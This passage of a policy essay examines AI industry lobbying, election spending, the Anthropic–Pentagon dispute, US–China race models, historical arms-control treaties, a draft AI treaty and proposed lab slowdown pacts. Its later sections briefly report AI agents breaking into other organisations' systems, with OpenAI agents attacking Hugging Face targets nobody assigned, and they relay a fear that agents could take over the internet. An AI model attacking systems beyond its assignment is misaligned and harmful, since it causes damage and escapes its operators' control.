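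Google, Microsoft and Meta lobby on many subjects, so only part of their spending concerns AI. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the speed of the increase is more informative than the amounts, which are small for companies of their size. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent more on lobbying than the chipmaker Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*).

### Election spending in 2026

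Much more money went into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the November midterms. Some of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Some went to non-profits that do not have to name their donors.

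Two networks with opposite aims dominated, and each has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. Most of the details below come from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The fundraising totals are the groups' own figures, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

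| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and a national law that overrides state AI laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic ($40 million to an affiliated non-profit), its chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Funds raised | Over $140 million by April 2026, with affiliates | Over $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
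| New York's 12th District | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

Anthropic (2026) says that its $40 million pays for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence any candidate's election. Even with this restriction, a group that receives money for one purpose can spend more of its remaining money on other purposes. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports no such restriction on Amodei's personal donation.

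Bores, a Democratic state legislator, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and his race for Congress became the most expensive fight between the networks. He lost the June primary, although the groups supporting him spent far more than Leading the Future. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without gaining an opponent of regulation.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Among competitive races, it spent the most in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost. Stan puts the spending on that race at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million.

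Public First also had mixed results. It spent $600,000 opposing Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat, and $960,000 on the primary campaign of Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who lost. By White's count on the morning after the election, candidates supported by AI or cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by then. Cryptocurrency groups provided most of the money in those races, so the count is a poor measure of what AI money achieved.

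The spending may have been useful despite the losses. White argues that such groups give to near-certain winners to buy or reward loyalty, and to improve the groups' own success rate. In Thompson's account of institutional corruption, donors often gain access more than particular decisions, and a safe winner can provide access for years. Other politicians may also avoid AI safety bills for fear of being the next target, though this threat has probably weakened since the midterms. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

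### The fight over state laws

Leading the Future's main aim is federal pre-emption, a national law that would override state rules on AI. The case for it is reasonable, since a company might otherwise have to follow fifty sets of rules. But if Congress replaces state laws with only weak rules, companies gain at the expense of public protection.

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, after many Republicans joined Democrats in objecting to the freeze. In December President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia refused, campaigned against AI super PACs and won election to the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*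 (2026).

Democratic officials have also sometimes taken the industry's side. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after securing changes that narrowed it. Neither decision proves that the industry had captured the governor. Newsom argued that the California bill singled out large models whether or not they were used in risky ways, and a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that Anthropic supported.

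### Officials with investments and job prospects

Federal criminal law generally bars executive-branch officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. The government can waive this rule if it decides that an official's financial interest is too small to affect their work. In 2025 the White House gave David Sacks, who was then advising Trump on cryptocurrency and AI, a waiver for each.

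In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, directly or through his firm, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. It reported that policies he supported could help many of these companies. Ethics specialists and Democratic politicians criticised the arrangement. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger". His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules, that he had sold the investments he was told to sell, and that government service had cost him money.

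Sacks may well have held the same views without any investments, since many people with no money in AI also favour light regulation. But the waiver depends on the idea that only a large financial interest distorts judgement. In the experiments on auditors and advisers described earlier, people became biased even when they had almost nothing to gain. These results are a reason to doubt the standard for waivers for any official.

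The conflict-of-interest law does not cover members of Congress, and politicians in both parties have owned shares in AI and chip companies while voting on laws that affect those companies. A 2012 law requires members to disclose their trades within 45 days.

Officials also take jobs at the companies. Few employers outside government want their expertise, so an official who offends the leading companies may have few places to work next. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, later joined Anthropic, whose models the institute had tested. Dean Ball worked on AI policy in Trump's White House before joining OpenAI. Neither move is evidence that the official did the company a favour.

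### Anthropic, the Pentagon and rival suppliers

Governments are also customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it insisted that suppliers allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for domestic surveillance.

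On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. The government usually applies this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

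A large buyer can weaken suppliers' limits by making them compete. Suppose two suppliers want a contract worth 100, and a supplier that drops its limits loses staff and reputation worth 20. If both keep their limits, the buyer has to accept them and each supplier gets half the work, worth 50. If one drops its limits, it wins the whole contract and is left with 80, while the other gets nothing. If both drop them, each is left with 30. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, since both suppliers drop their limits and get 30 when they could have had 50, but here the buyer benefits.

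Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees described the negotiations in much this way in an open letter, accusing the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. But xAI had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, so an agreement between the other companies might not have been enough.

OpenAI disputes that it gave in. Altman said its agreement contained the same two limits that Anthropic wanted. Critics answered that the agreement relied too heavily on existing law, which might permit some of the surveillance Anthropic had tried to prevent. OpenAI soon added clearer wording on surveillance, and Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked opportunistic. If OpenAI's limits are as strong as Anthropic's, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for terms it accepted from OpenAI, but if they are weaker, the rivalry between the companies got the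 Pentagon looser terms.

The Pentagon also had a serious argument that an elected government, rather than a private supplier, should decide how to use its armed forces. It saw a military risk in depending on a product whose maker could restrict its use.

Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but not to use the dispute to make other agencies cut ties with Anthropic or to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

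On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a 2018 law. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. They found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company had campaigned for AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The label continued to bar the military and its contractors from using Claude. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including a further appeal.

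The rulings do more to settle what the government may do than to change what other suppliers learn from its conduct. A company that loses one contract because of its safety limits can accept the loss. If it also risks losing other customers, keeping those limits becomes much more expensive, and its rivals can see that. The government that would have to enforce safety rules on AI companies has then given them a reason to avoid setting strict limits of their own.

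### The Trump administration's changing position

The administration resisted new rules for most of 2025 and early 2026, arguing that they would hold back American companies in the race with China. But during the summer it began to intervene. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that fears about cyberattacks led officials to restrict or delay access first to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and that officials privately admitted a completely hands-off approach could not last.

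In September Vice President JD Vance said AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", TechRadar reported. But on 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

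Trump had therefore moved from dismissing the danger to accepting some safeguards, but not strong rules. He may have done so because AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, because some of the companies were asking for regulation, or because voters had turned against parts of the industry. In November, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Democrats won control of Congress. Trump's change of position suggests that no single company controls the administration's policy. It is weaker evidence that the industry as a whole doesn't control it, because the industry was divided.

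### When companies know best, or mean what they say

Wei and colleagues call some industry influence inevitable and desirable, because companies know things about their systems that regulators need to know. Regulators who lack that knowledge may require tests that miss the real danger. But as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes, policymakers who recognise their own ignorance ask for help from companies that are "not disinterested".

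Companies may also be sincere when they lobby for rules. By summer 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published proposals for outside testing of the most powerful models. Critics fear that such rules would entrench these companies, which can afford lawyers and security teams that smaller rivals cannot. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors face new costs. Another interviewee thought that some companies do put public safety first.

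In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written before he joined OpenAI, Ball argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. He worries as much that other groups, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, might capture an AI regulator and use it to protect their jobs from AI.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that even a selfish firm can want a good rule, so whether a company's proposal would work matters more than why the company made it. Still, a company's support for a rule is more convincing when the rule would burden it at least as much as its rivals, and when its lobbyists say the same in private as its executives do in public. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly supported AI regulation were much less supportive in private.

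### Remedies for capture

The federal centre that tests AI models is part of the US Department of Commerce, which also promotes exports of American AI. An independent safety agency would not have to weigh failed tests against export goals, but the history of aviation suggests that separating promotion from regulation is not enough. Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the FAA's main duties in 1996, and the agency still depended on Boeing for information at the time of the 737 MAX crashes more than twenty years later.

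**Technical staff inside government.** A few dozen FAA employees oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work. A regulator with more of its own engineers could have checked more of that work. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a government can hire people able to test advanced models, though companies can usually pay them more. Expertise can also change which policies officials support. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that technically trained aides sometimes make congressional offices less likely to support the most extreme regulation. The aides may have better judgement, or they may share the industry's outlook.

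**Cooling-off periods.** American law bars many senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year or more after they leave, but it generally lets them take jobs at companies they used to oversee. A ban on such jobs would weaken the incentive to please a future employer, but it would also discourage AI researchers from entering government. Paying officials during the waiting period would make the ban less of a deterrent.

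**Disclosure and divestment.** Most of the experts in the study doubted that transparency alone would do much to limit the industry's influence. In the experiment with the jar of coins, advisers exaggerated more after disclosing their interest, which supports that doubt. Disclosure is more useful to people who can investigate, such as the journalists who used public filings to examine Sacks's investments. Requiring officials to sell their AI holdings before they work on AI policy would remove the interest itself.

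These remedies would not affect an official who owns no shares, wants no job in the industry and sincerely believes that slowing American companies would let China win. Companies often make that argument to policymakers, and the people Wei and colleagues interviewed described it as a form of agenda-setting. The argument could still be correct, depending on how China would respond.

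## Rivalry between states

American companies and officials often answer calls for restraint by saying that if the United States slows down, China will not. If they are right, slowing down unilaterally would give up an American lead and make the world little safer. But the claim also gives companies a patriotic reason to oppose rules that would cost them money, and gives officials a reason to promote the industry instead of restraining it. Chinese companies and officials can make the same argument by pointing to American speed, so each country's use of it makes the other's more plausible.

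Even if the claim is true, it is an argument only against one country slowing down alone, not against a slowdown that both countries undertake and can verify.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. He expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task) to give whoever has it first a decisive military advantage, which a dictatorship might use to make its rule permanent. He also argues that a country with a "healthy lead" can use some of it to work on safety and can negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength, while a country level with its rival can do neither. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that a race is most dangerous when the leaders are close.

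Dario Amodei wrote in the same year that democracies should use AI "to achieve robust military superiority". Amodei runs an AI company, and Aschenbrenner went on to run an investment fund that bets on AI, which is a reason to check their premises but not to dismiss them.

*The Manhattan Trap*, which opposes racing, gives a numerical example of how a government might reason. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence now and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Building then carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for holding back, so a government that cares above all about its own survival will build. But the example treats the 20% as fixed, and an agreement that cut it to 5% would reverse the decision.

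### The case that the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments know it. They argue that these assumptions make a race disastrous, because a state would have to survive three dangers to win.

The first risk of a race between states to build AI is war. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent to a rival's AI has reason to attack the rival's data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. The United States could avoid this if China did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. It could try to keep its project secret, but the data centres would be too large to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither country could spare time for safety.

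A state that avoided war might still lose control of its superintelligence. The system would give it a decisive advantage only by improving too fast for rivals to keep up, and the faster it improved, the less time the state would have to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory could end American democracy. A state with an 80% chance of getting past each of these three dangers would have only about a 51% chance of getting past them all.

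The two authors call the race a trust dilemma because of these dangers. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, a threshold far below the two-thirds in the earlier example. If the dangers are this great, even quite unreliable inspections can make restraint worthwhile.

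The conclusion depends on governments seeing the same dangers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose a race, but they give reasons to doubt that a state would start a war over it. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and neither country would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, however, and they still fear that a race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war.

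### When acceleration pays

In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examine how the danger of a race to AGI changes two countries' incentives, without assuming how great it is. Each country chooses between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If at least one accelerates, both suffer an expected loss of *c* from accidents, misuse or war.

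If a country accelerates and its rival does not, the country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better chance of winning, and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, it is a trust dilemma, which the report calls a coordination game. With invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 0.2 for *x*, the gain is 24.

| One country's expected payoff | When *c* is 10 | When *c* is 40 |
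|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| It alone keeps to the normal pace | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

In the right-hand column, a country should keep to the normal pace only if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to do the same. This threshold is the gain divided by the loss, or 24/40. If the loss were 240, the threshold would be 10%, close to the figure that follows from the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, so the two models are compatible.

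The RAND model assumes that a second reckless project adds no danger beyond the first, so a country always does better to accelerate if its rival has. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. If a second project added more than 24 to the expected harm in the example, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival accelerated.

In a second version, the countries continue until AGI arrives, earning ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Suppose *c* is 10 and a country earns 2 more per round when both are careful than when it alone accelerates. If each country sticks to its chosen pace, mutual care is stable only while the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is below 12.5%. Mutual care can therefore become unstable as AGI gets closer.

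### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute is about facts, such as how decisive a lead would be. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrents, while the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect those deterrents. If AI spreads gradually through economies, as electricity did, a state loses much less by coming second. That weakens both the case for racing and the argument that a race would lead to war.

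The length of the lead matters too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Spies could shorten that time by stealing a finished model. A pause could easily use up a six-month lead, as those who favor racing argue, but six months also leaves little time for the safety work that Aschenbrenner hoped a lead would allow.

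Nobody knows how likely a loss of control is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. In the numerical example above, a government that put the risk of losing control at 1% would build even if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, while one that put the risk at 30% would hold back even without an agreement.

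### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the rhetoric of the AI race, disputes that China is in such a race. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that some of these people probably believe the story and others may be exaggerating deliberately. They also say that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if officials are alarmed.

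Chinese policy gives this view some support. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through the economy, not for reaching AGI first. Rendall and colleagues also see little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons projects, and Chinese companies publish many of their best models. The US government has not always acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China.

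There is evidence on the other side. DeepSeek's founder has said the company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive named superintelligence as its goal in September 2025. The London think tank Chatham House cites a forecast that Chinese investment in AI would reach $98 billion in 2025, up 48% in a year, compared with $110 billion of private investment in the United States. Outsiders also cannot rule out a secret state project.

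The public evidence therefore shows strong Chinese competition but not a crash programme to win world dominance. This undermines the claim that the United States must race because China is racing. It is weaker evidence against the claim that China would carry on if the United States stopped, since companies that only want to sell good AI would still have a strong reason to catch up. Talk of a race might, however, persuade the Chinese government to start one.

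### The missile gap

The United States has overestimated a rival before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1959 and 500 by 1961. The agencies had little evidence of actual production, so they based their estimate on what Soviet factories could produce.

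Several people and organizations gained from the fear of a "missile gap". The US Air Force wanted more missiles and tended to make the highest estimates. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who hoped to become president, got some of his figures from an executive at Convair, the company that built the Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also gained and boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

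President Eisenhower doubted the estimates, partly because American spy planes had found no large force of missiles, but he did not want to reveal the flights. From August 1960, satellites photographed far more of the Soviet Union than the planes had. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now put the true number at about four, fewer than America had.

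The Kennedy administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Better evidence had settled the argument about numbers, but by then the programme had its own supporters and momentum. Many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for Soviet weakness, so exaggerating the Soviet threat may have helped to create a real one.

The episode shows that people who would profit from a threat are poor judges of its size, and that independent observation can correct them. It does not show that fears about Chinese AI are wrong. Satellites would be less useful for assessing AI, because their images can show a large data centre but not which model it is training.

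### A treaty without inspection

A government can also be too trusting. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed in 1972, bans developing or stockpiling germ weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that made biological weapons under the cover of civilian medicine. The programme, which also included the military's own laboratories, came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the plant. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist,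 Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the United States was running a similar programme until he visited American sites in 1991. If many of his colleagues believed the same, inspections might have reduced Soviet cheating by reassuring them as well as by exposing it. But the United States had publicly given up its germ weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme soon after signing the treaty. Opportunism explains that expansion at least as well as fear of an American programme does.

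In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because they might expose its companies' secrets and its own defensive research. The same objection would apply more strongly to an AI treaty, because inspectors would be examining the companies' most valuable secret.

### How the Montreal Protocol made joining worthwhile

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more hopeful example. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The ozone layer protects everyone, so a country could hope to benefit while others bore the cost of cutting CFCs. Yet every country has joined, and together they have ended nearly all CFC production.

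In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives trade restrictions much of the credit for the Montreal Protocol's success. The protocol barred its members from trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and restricted trade with them in some products containing CFCs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying out saves a country 3 but loses it 0.1 in trade for each member. With 10 members it loses only 1 and stays out, but once there are more than 30 it does better to join. The restrictions thus gave countries a reason to do what most others did, rather than to freeload. To get past the tipping point, the protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries that together used two thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it. A fund created in 1990 helped poorer countries pay for the change.

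The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. American officials expected large cuts in CFCs to prevent so many skin cancers that the cuts would pay for themselves even if other countries did little. Chemical companies could profit from selling substitutes. Cheating can also be detected by measuring the air, where illegal AI training leaves no comparable trace. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

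A similar restriction on trade in AI chips could push most countries to join an AI treaty, because few can make advanced chips themselves. It would put less pressure on China, which is developing its own chips, and on the United States, whose companies design most of the best ones. Those two governments would have to be persuaded in some other way.

### What an AI treaty would have to check

Scher and colleagues have drafted an unusually detailed treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Under the treaty, a council initially made up of the United States and China would oversee a technical body and could veto its decisions.

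The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors |
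| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless the technical body makes an exception for something like medical AI |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10²³ | Banned |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model when the authors chose the numbers, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

To enforce these limits, governments would keep track of chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors. Each country would have 120 days to hand over a list of its chips, and would then update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. The limit of 16 matches the limits on training, since that many chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

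Large data centres are easy to find because of their size and electricity use. According to the paper, intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. It is unclear whether they could find sites with 1,000, and sites with fewer than 100 would probably be quite difficult to find. To find these small sites, the treaty would depend on sales records, interviews, whistleblowers and the honesty of the government concerned, which could undermine its own search if it wanted to hide chips.

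Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were being used for, because the draft lets companies run existing models but restricts training new ones. Chips that could report this reliably from a distance were still two to five years away by the authors' estimate, so inspectors would have to visit in person.

Better algorithms could defeat the treaty's limits on training runs. By one estimate, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in little more than four years, a training run small enough to need no permission could match one that the treaty bans today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, and proposes to check compliance by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. This ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty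 to verify, because a small research team is much easier to hide than a data centre.

The draft also assumes that countries act before anyone has trained a model that can do much of AI research. The authors warn that if such models already exist, a treaty would have to control their use as well as the training of new ones. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI research makes this assumption less safe than when they wrote.

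Inspection could itself be corrupted. Either country's inspectors could block the other's medium-sized training runs, for commercial reasons as easily as for safety. They would also see the code and data, and the technical body could ask for copies of the models. Chatham House says China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training methods, and that the United States sees no reason to restrict its companies by treaty when it could do so by domestic law.

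*The Manhattan Trap* draws on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten the inspected state's security. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, because a project to build it would stand out from ordinary uses of AI. That seems optimistic, because companies now train their most advanced models for the same customers as their other products, and often on the same kinds of chips.

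### The diplomacy of 2026

Governments have not agreed to anything close to this draft. On 24 September 2026, President Xi Jinping visited the White House and called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted limits on it, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue under the current administration.

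Both governments then published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which announce a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by or in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither passage limits what anyone may build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The American text does so, but the Chinese government's English version still says "AI".

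An incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's systems, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But it would not let either side check what the other is training.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which also reported that Washington had tightened its limits on exports of AI chips to China just before the meeting. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America did not find this agreement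 in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their written accounts.

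On 9 November six other countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promise to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The promises are public, but without those four they do little to reassure a country or company that fears being overtaken.

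On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He has no power to make them do it. Chatham House warns that the UN's need for consensus tends to weaken agreements, and thinks a strong system may come only after a crisis has made inaction worse for states than cooperation.

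## Agreements between companies to slow down, and competition law

While governments talked, the leading American companies discussed slowing down among themselves. Such talks could help in a trust dilemma, but American law has long treated agreements between competitors to hold back as harmful to customers. On 18 September 2026, six days after Anthropic's chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown, four customers sued Anthropic and three of its rivals, alleging that the companies had agreed to one.

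### From a conditional offer to a lawsuit

In June, Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as saying it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic wanted developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. It acknowledged that a pause also needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who judges. It argued that if one company paused alone, the only result would be a new front-runner.

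An earlier appeal set no such conditions. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from technology, asked all developers to pause training of their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed the employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Of these, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. Their signatures did not commit any company to slowing down.

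On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown because AI had greatly sped up its own development since about the summer, and because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but he wrote that an extra year or two of safety work could now greatly reduce the danger.

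According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, by the blogger Trent (2026), Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed within hours. President Trump rejected the idea, and David Sacks opposed giving the companies any protection from antitrust law.

Amodei had written that some of the conversations he wanted would need a narrow waiver from competition law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes what happened next. Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The following day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, followed three days later.

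### What Anthropic promised and what it proposed

Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from their governments, on common safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

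On 30 November, in a second essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation and described some voluntary measures.

| Proposed law | Anthropic's nearest voluntary step |
|---|---|
| Developers assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents | It publishes risk reports, with some information removed |
| Government agencies, or outsiders they license, test frontier models | It lets outside organisations test some models |
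| Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators | A METR team has worked inside the company since October |
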